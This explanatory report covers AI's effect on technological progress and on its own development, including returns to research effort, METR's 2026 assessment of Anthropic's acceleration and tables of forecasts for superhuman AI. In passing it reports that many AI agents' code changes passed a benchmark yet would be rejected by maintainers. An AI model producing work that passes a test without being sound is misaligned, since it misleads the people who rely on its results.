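oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that a slow start doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies, since effects can be gradual at first and abrupt later. The economics blog Noahpinion makes a more specific point, drawing on studies of electrification and of machines with built-in computing. A technology usually has to become useful enough before adopting it makes sense, and from then on the productivity of that particular user rises very fast. Both accounts fit the same history, in which one factory changes within a few years while the country takes decades because its factories do not all change together. The disagreement is about how many users AI will bring past the threshold at once. General-purpose software that already runs on people's computers could reach many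 of them at once, which motors that needed new buildings could not.

Adoption may also have slowed for reasons that predate AI. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, by the Economic Innovation Group, an American policy institute, draws on the finding by Fort and colleagues that firms get as many ideas per research dollar as ever. It suggests that the bottleneck lies elsewhere, perhaps in ideas spreading more slowly from leading firms to the rest, in slower workforce growth, which holds back new companies, or in large firms using political connections to avoid competition. None of these would improve if AI produced more ideas. The paper does not test these explanations.

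### The gains from ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, also thought research would not drive most of the gains, but they expected much faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argued that formal research explains only a small part of past growth in output per worker, and that much of the rest came from giving workers more equipment. They also doubted that AI could automate research early, because researchers run equipment, manage people and handle unexpected problems, and an AI system able to do all of that could probably do most other jobs too. They expected AI to grow the economy mainly by adding a vast number of workers in every occupation.

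Jones and Tonetti's history gives this some support. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. But those gains depended on people inventing better machines, so the figure shows that automation is valuable, not that research matters little. Weak links also limit ordinary work. If AI did every desk job but no physical job, the economy would still be limited by how much builders, nurses and drivers could do.

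Later in 2025 Erdil and Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI with the aim of automating all work. They have based their careers on their forecast and now have a commercial interest in it.

If they are right, AI could transform the economy quickly without a century of new inventions. Governments would then have to respond to lost jobs and concentrated wealth before many new technologies arrived.

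### Ways around the slow step

One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's replies to the bottleneck argument is that AI could help researchers learn more from each experiment. With enough cheap AI labor, a laboratory could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the most informative experiments and studying the results. Novo Nordisk's fewer rounds of testing and Sanofi's skipped study are some evidence for a milder version of this claim, though both examples come from the companies themselves. Nobody has shown that the gain keeps growing with more AI labor, and at some point further analysis of a noisy experiment yields no new information.

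The evidence is stronger for simulation, as in the fusion controller, and for reusing old data, as in AlphaFold. MacAskill and Moorhouse would extend simulation to materials, robotics, how drugs move through the body and even the social sciences. But medicine has neither an accurate simulator nor a large archive of correct answers for predicting whether acting on a new target will help patients.

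Researchers can also run trials in parallel, which mainly produces more results a year. It shortens a single project only where steps that used to follow one another can overlap, as they did for Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine. In 2020, the companies went from the published genetic sequence of the virus to the first authorisation in less than eleven months, with a final trial of more than 40,000 people. They overlapped the trial phases, and infections were so common that the final trial soon had enough cases to compare the vaccine with a placebo. AI had little to do with the speed. The example shows that some delays in medicine come from caution and cost rather than biology, but most diseases progress too slowly for a trial to finish in months, and few projects attract as much money.

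There is less evidence about AI's own development. Chan and colleagues report no direct evidence on how much slow processes, mainly training runs that can take three months or more, would hold back progress, and no data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

### Robots that build factories

Robots would ease the bottleneck directly by doing physical work that laboratories and building sites lack the workers for. Today they speed up routine laboratory steps, though at A-Lab identifying the product remained the weak point. MacAskill and Moorhouse go further and describe an "industrial explosion". Because machines have always needed people to run and repair them, a country gains less from each extra machine it adds. If AI and dextrous robots could do almost all skilled work, they could mine the materials, make the parts, assemble more robots and build the factories, power plants and chips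 for the next round. An industrial base that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold in ten years, while one that doubled every five years would grow fourfold.

Growth depends heavily on whether AI automates all of the work or almost all of it. If people still had to do 5 percent of the work, and nothing could replace it, each worker could support at most 20 times as much production as before. Growth would then depend on the number of workers again. The same threshold separates explosive from slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's model.

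MacAskill and Moorhouse see two main obstacles for robots, control and cost. They wrote in early 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person. Some surgical robots can peel a quail's egg without breaking the membrane, but a human operator guides them. Solar power offers a precedent for falling costs. The price of panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, so the price fell by about 27 percent each time capacity doubled. If robot prices followed the same pattern, a thousandfold increase in the number of robots would make them about 24 times cheaper.

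The solar record is good evidence that mass production cuts costs, but the decline took nearly half a century, and solar panels, unlike robots, have no joints or fingers to wear out. No existing factory comes close to making all its own machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect a gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. Even after that, robots could build laboratories but could not shorten a trial that has to run for a year.

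## AI that speeds up its own development

AI research has fewer slow physical steps than medicine or fusion, because almost all of it happens on computers. A more capable AI model can also help researchers in every other field, including chemists and chip designers, as soon as a company releases it. If AI made its own development much faster, all of these researchers would get better tools sooner.

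The extreme case is the "intelligence explosion" that Good imagined in 1965. Chan and colleagues define it as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. They accept that even AI that outthinks people might not greatly speed up technology as a whole, since experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time.

### The loop step by step

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments to test them, running the experiments and analysing the results. AI already helps with all four, most of all with the code for experiments. It can sometimes predict which of two ideas will score better on a test, occasionally more accurately than human experts. AI's help with this research could create a feedback loop.

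1. A company uses its best AI model for part of this work, so research goes faster.
2. The research produces better software, such as a training method that gets a more capable model out of the same chips, or a way to run the same model on fewer chips.
3. The company puts the improved model to work on its own research almost immediately.
4. The same chips now support more AI researchers, or better ones, and they take over more of the work.
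5. The next improvement arrives sooner, provided the extra effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

AI can also help design better chips, but a new chip has to wait for a factory, so each round of that loop takes years. The software loop could run on chips the company already owns, so Chan and colleagues focus on it. Earlier technologies had feedback loops too. Engineers use computers to design computers, for example. Chan and colleagues think the AI loop may differ because AI could take over a growing share of the research, and eventually all of it.

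By one estimate, OpenAI's chips could run enough AI to do the work of about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models produced on one set of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. It assumes that AI as good as a human expert would need about as much computing power as today's models, and it counts all the chips OpenAI uses for running models, including those that serve its customers.

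### Returns to research effort

The loop could fail at the fifth step, depending on the returns to research effort, r. This is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. In the growth equation, r = λ/β, where λ measures how much extra researchers add and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose AI does all the research and the company's stock of chips is fixed. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers, so effort rises in proportion to A, the quality of the software. The growth equation becomes

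growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant. If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and growth speeds up as the software improves. If r is below 1, growth slows down. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

With λ = 1 (no duplication), r = 1.2 gives a β of 0.83, and each doubling of software efficiency takes about 11% less time than the last. At r = 0.8, β is 1.25 and each doubling takes about 19% more time. The table assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues use as the recent pace of software progress. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

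| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 21 months | 9.2 years |
| 1 | the same | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 1.6 months | 2.4 years |

A small difference in r has a large effect because it compounds. At r = 1.2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within about 3.4 years, which is impossible. Computational and physical limits must eventually push r below 1, but nobody knows how much progress would happen before then.

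### How large r is

The main estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared progress in three subfields of AI with the number of people publishing papers in each. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying values to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. If they held and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

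The uncertainty is large enough to reverse the conclusion. The 90 percent intervals for the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and two of them include values below 1. If the value were 0.4 and λ were 1, each doubling would take about three times as long as the last.

The tenfold projection also depends on λ. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75. With that value and the same r, reaching the tenfold pace would take about two and a half years. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and both numbers affect how quickly.

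A λ above 1 could mean that researchers make each other more productive, or that something else was helping them. Computing power is the obvious candidate, because it grew rapidly over the same period. Chan and colleagues warn that such help would make r look too high. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, bring large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. With a fixed stock of chips, further discoveries of that kind might help much less.

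Other omissions bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, including better ways for models to use tools. Counting only the number of AI researchers also ignores gains in their quality. Separately, the estimates measure how efficiently companies train models, but the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently companies run them. Nobody knows whether r is similar for both.

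### Computing power, hard tasks and slow processes

The second of the four frictions that Chan and colleagues consider, after diminishing returns, is limited computing power. Researchers test ideas by training models, so a million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would compete for time on them. In a 2025 paper, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu concluded from limited data that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

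More efficient software does not solve this problem by itself. Suppose a new method doubles what each chip can achieve. The company can run twice as many experiments of the old size, but its next model is also effectively twice as large, so each useful experiment must double in size too, and the company can run no more of them than before. The problem eases if small experiments reliably predict what will work in large ones. Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and AI might help them do it better, but we can't tell from the published data whether that would be enough.

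Training data could run short as well. On current trends, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Companies have partly escaped this limit in mathematics and coding by checking models' answers automatically. AI research offers similar feedback, because an agent can change a training method and measure whether the model improves.

The third friction is that some tasks are hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti call these "weak links." In a theoretical paper from July 2026, Tom Davidson and co-authors found that, under certain conditions, automation could overcome weak links if it advanced fast enough in both software and hardware.

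The fourth friction is slow processes, above all long training runs. At the projected tenfold pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks, less than half the length of a three-month training run. Companies would therefore need to make training much shorter or keep improving a model they had already trained. Both are possible to some extent, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either can go.

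### What the companies measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their research AI does. Chan and colleagues report that the share of approved code at Anthropic written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. According to ratings by Anthropic's own models, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

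These figures show how much work AI does, but a company can hand over a lot of work without improving its models much faster. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, lists several attempts to connect the two in its *Notes*. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa considered Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI, and argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone more than doubled what individual researchers could do. Coding tests call for caution, because METR had found in March that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed a popular benchmark.

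Choosing what to work on seems harder to automate than doing the work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remained when it had to choose goals, in engineering as well as research. If progress depends mainly on choosing the right experiments, faster execution will speed it up less than the share of automated work suggests.

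OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene, according to Help Net Security. Chan and colleagues write that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

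The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Use can rise even when results are flat, because a company can delegate more of the work its models already do well. But flat results would be a poor sign for the loop, which needs each model to be a better researcher than the last.

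### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic invited METR to examine whether its models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

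METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. According to quotations in thezvi's commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on the chips Anthropic used for training, staff numbers, internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own. They also interviewed about 15 key staff, though not on particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

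Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic made about as much progress on the index in one year as it had in the previous two.

Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7-fold, and METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anyone who tracks only public releases would miss a rapid improvement in models that only Anthropic can use. thezvi, who thinks the acceleration is real and alarming, concedes that the public models alone could fit a steady pace with one jump.

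*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, in which case part of its acceleration would not mean that AI as a whole was advancing faster. Some of the rivals' progress may also be in unreleased models, which were not assessed because this assessment covered only Anthropic.

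METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks that are easy to test, so it may overstate the improvement on messier work. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

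### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the effects of the different causes simply add up, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, which is 80 percent of the rise to 1.9.

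Anthropic's researchers still direct the work, mostly using AI as an assistant. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. They had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because individual speedups are not the same as a speedup for the whole company.

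METR (2026) had already criticised a similar survey in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report. It objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines such claims more strictly. A fourfold gain means that a company would be equally happy with no AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. According to the post, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's AI had reached that level. The post predates METR's assessment, but METR's much lower estimate for the whole company is consistent with that view.

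A twelvefold gain for staff and a twofold gain for the company could both be true. By Amdahl's law, making 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged doubles the overall pace. Even if that 55 percent took no time, the overall pace would be only 2.2 times the original, so going faster would require speeding up the other 45 percent. These shares are illustrative, since METR did not publish a breakdown.

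METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the following 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. There were also signs that AI would soon make more research contributions entirely on its own.

### What Anthropic kept private

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted, but outside readers cannot check the most important steps of the argument. Even researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

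Some facts make METR's conclusion more credible. Its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Neither had an obvious motive to exaggerate. Anthropic's motives were more mixed because it was preparing to go public, but it did not write the conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports that some members of METR's team disagreed about the evidence.

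Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. The public version of its August risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one indicator in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

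The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but a company that promises to act at a threshold has reason to care which side it is on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

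Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day METR published. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he accepted many of METR's conclusions and added that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

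### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI can double the pace of research without starting an intelligence explosion. Suppose one model doubles the pace and each later model adds half as much as the one before. The pace rises to 2 times its original level, then 2.5, then 2.75, and levels off just below 3. An explosion would require later models to keep raising the pace by large amounts.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors call acceleration self-sustaining when AI is enough to keep AI progress accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and the chips used for training. This is a demanding test, and an explosion driven by software alone has to pass it, because by definition it cannot rely on new chips. Chan and colleagues, who cite the paper, write that the productivity gains from automation had not yet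 reached the necessary threshold, although newer systems were probably approaching it.

METR's assessment came out more than three months after that paper and does not show that Anthropic has passed the test. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it did not show that the acceleration would continue if compute stopped growing. The r in Chan and colleagues' projection has the same weakness because it comes from years when computing power was rising quickly.

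Naam's essay also predates the assessment, so he could not consider Anthropic's unreleased models. The models' test scores weaken any argument that AI had stopped improving, at least on well-specified tasks, but they do not refute his point about real research tasks at OpenAI. The same few people wrote much of the evidence on both sides. Whitfill, for example, helped produce the estimates of r, the warning about computing power and the paper on self-sustaining acceleration.

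Better estimates of r would require data on how AI companies divide their research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI systems that do research. The companies have those figures but have not published most of them.

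## How fast AI is improving and what forecasters expect

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, but two public measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, track models from many developers over several years. Forecasters use both to estimate when AI will match people at AI research and other work.

### METR's time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each takes a person. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 percent. METR also calculates an 80 percent horizon, which is always much shorter, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A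 12-hour horizon means that the model fails about half of the tasks that would take a person 12 hours, not that the model itself works for 12 hours.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50 percent horizon of about three and a half minutes. GPT-5 reached about three and a half hours in August 2025, though METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to a fifth. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and that spring METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

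Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every six and a half months, or grown 3.6-fold a year. When METR released the current version of the measure in January 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or grown about 17-fold a year. Later estimates of the doubling time, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute for the 80 percent horizon, are closer to four months, or eightfold growth a year.

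METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable because the task set has too few long tasks. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so it needs tasks that the model often fails. METR notes that most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less. The January version raised the number of longer tasks from 14 to 31, but if a model completes nearly all of them, METR has to guess where its success rate would fall to 50 percent, and one or two more failures could move the estimate by many hours. The measure therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down after the spring of 2026.

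It also gives little information about work outside software. Even for software, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that anyone knows what horizon AI would need to replace a company's human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

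### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index does not depend on a single set of tasks. It treats each test as having a difficulty D and each model as having a capability C, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−s(C − D))

where s is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from dozens of tests, so it can compare two models that took different ones. When models approach full marks on a test, Epoch AI can add harder tests and keep the scale going.

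Epoch AI set its capability scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These values are arbitrary, so they don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, and by mid-November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Zvi's blog post *AI #195*.

The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Other models improved by only 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on the index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. The index rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so the best public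 models have improved at a fairly steady pace since 2024. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic began later and includes unreleased models.

Progress on the index has been steady, but the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last, as Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* recounts. If spending stopped growing so quickly, progress might slow unless AI itself made up the difference.

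### What the forecasts are about

Forecasters who disagree by decades about "human-level AI" often have different events in mind. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, distinguishes several. An "automated coder" is AI that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI that a company would rather have working alone than the world's best human researchers working without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when the last two will arrive.

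Larger groups have forecast broader events. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions. The table also includes OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher and an extrapolation by Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the Anthropic assessment. Cotra calls her calculation naive in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

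| Date | Who | Event | Median, or other date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI Impacts, AI researchers | machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| October 2023 | AI Impacts, AI researchers | machines can take over every occupation | 2116 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
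| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | the same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, about 1,800 users | "weakly general AI", which passes exam-style tests and learns a video game | August 2028 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, about 1,900 users | "general AI", which must also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a company target) |
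| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | top-expert-dominating AI | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |
| November 2026 | Cotra | superintelligence | within a year, if the acceleration compounds |

Forecasts depend on the event chosen and on how the question is worded. Metaculus users expect AI that passes the written tests four years before AI that can also assemble a model car. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two AI Impacts dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart.

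The remaining gap reflects a real disagreement. The event the Forecasting Research Institute asked about is, if anything, easier to reach than top-expert-dominating AI, yet its experts' median date is more than twenty years later than the AI Futures Project's. The experts answered six months before METR's assessment, but that explains only part of the difference. A bigger reason is probably that the AI Futures Project expects an automated researcher to improve AI so quickly that AI soon automates the other occupations too.

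Economic growth would rise later than any of these events, because firms need time to adopt new tools. Someone could therefore expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and ordinary growth figures in 2030 without contradicting themselves.

### From twice the pace to superintelligence

Cotra starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled and calculates how much AI must have sped up the company's researchers to produce that result.

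1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. Since the extra computing power did not speed up, software must have improved 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. (That range follows if software supplied between half and two-thirds of the earlier progress.) She allows for a range of 2 to 3.
2. Software improvements depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, in the standard Cobb–Douglas formula, labour must speed up by the square of the improvement, or 4 to 9 times.
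3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months of it the necessary speed-up is higher still, perhaps 10 times.

Cotra notes that the result is close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff report for themselves. She compares the result to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than having a team of ten, since ten people rarely produce ten times as much useful work as one.

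The second step assumes that labour can always make up for scarce experiments, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1. At 0.5, the median that Ahmadpoor and Jones found for research teams, no amount of extra labour could more than double the rate of software improvement while experiments stayed on their old path, so a 2.5-fold increase would be impossible. If METR is right, either labour replaces experiments unusually well in AI research, or something besides labour has helped.

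The acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year only if it compounds, with each better model speeding up research by more than the last. Luisa Rodriguez, who presents a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives an example in which two years' worth of progress takes one year, and each further two years' worth takes half as long as the one before, so six months, then three months, then six weeks. All the steps after the first would together take less than a year, however many there were.

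The starting point is also in dispute. According to Rodriguez, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos got a one-off jump from a much larger training run, and that the remaining scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast. By Cotra's steps, that would require researchers to work only about three times as fast. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence other than the test scores, but Anthropic redacted that evidence, so outsiders can't check his claim.

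Lifland and colleagues tried several other extrapolations. Extending the current rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, even if progress gets no faster. Extrapolating from the speed-ups reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. They also ran their own model of AI progress and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, which gave a median date of February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. The methods roughly agree, but they all rely on METR's estimate, Anthropic's figures or both, so their agreement adds less confidence than agreement between independent estimates would.

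Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also considers superintelligence in 2027 a serious possibility. But he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50 percent, and notes that small changes in an accelerating trend can greatly shift its end date. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier that year, he would have said this would take most of a decade.

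### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have erred in both directions. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP in 2026 that the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, and that the lead author's median forecast had already moved somewhat later by publication. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent.

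AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had, partly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before fully automating it. That assumed speedup proved too low. The team now derives a 1.7-fold speedup in progress from METR's assessment, but in August 2026 even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of AI reaching that speedup by November. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

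Forecasters outside the team also tended to overestimate AI's 2025 test scores, according to a review by Epoch AI, although the reviewer advised against reading much into one year. The review also explains that Lifland and the founders of Mechanize disagree about when AI will match people at most work more because they differ on how much test scores reveal than because they expect different scores.

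Forecasts for 2026 mostly underestimated progress. Ryan Greenblatt, who had forecast a much smaller speed-up than METR found, now says he was seriously wrong, according to Rodriguez. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. AI researchers had underestimated it before. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by AI Impacts, their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. In 2020, Cotra estimated a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2052.

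Some forecasts cannot be judged yet. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, expected the horizon to grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR has too few long tasks to check this. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, a deadline that has not passed. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave this a chance of about 6 percent, but he later raised his estimate of AI's effect on research.

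### The event that "every technology" requires

An automated coder would not be enough to speed up every technology, because programming is a small part of most research. A superhuman AI researcher would speed up AI development and could help other fields only through the better models it produced. Top-expert-dominating AI comes closest to speeding up every technology, since it could do the thinking in every field. Its arrival roughly matches the start of MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade. But forecasts of when AI could do that thinking don't cover how much faster batteries or medicines would then improve.

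In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. She suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect it to become very capable soon but to change the physical world slowly.

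None of the forecasts in the table answers her question. The closest survey question comes from AI Impacts, which in 2022 asked researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate how likely this was to dramatically increase the worldwide pace of technological improvement, for example tenfold. The median answer was 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty. Most of these researchers thus expected a large speed-up eventually, but not at once. The question covered the worldwide pace as a whole, not each technology separately.

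## What it means for AI to outpace governance

Even if the fastest forecasts of AI progress are right, governance will not necessarily fail. People who say that AI is outpacing governance may mean any of three things:

- AI's capabilities grow faster than the rules about them change.
- A dangerous capability becomes widely available before a safeguard against it works.
- Harm becomes irreversible before anyone corrects its cause.

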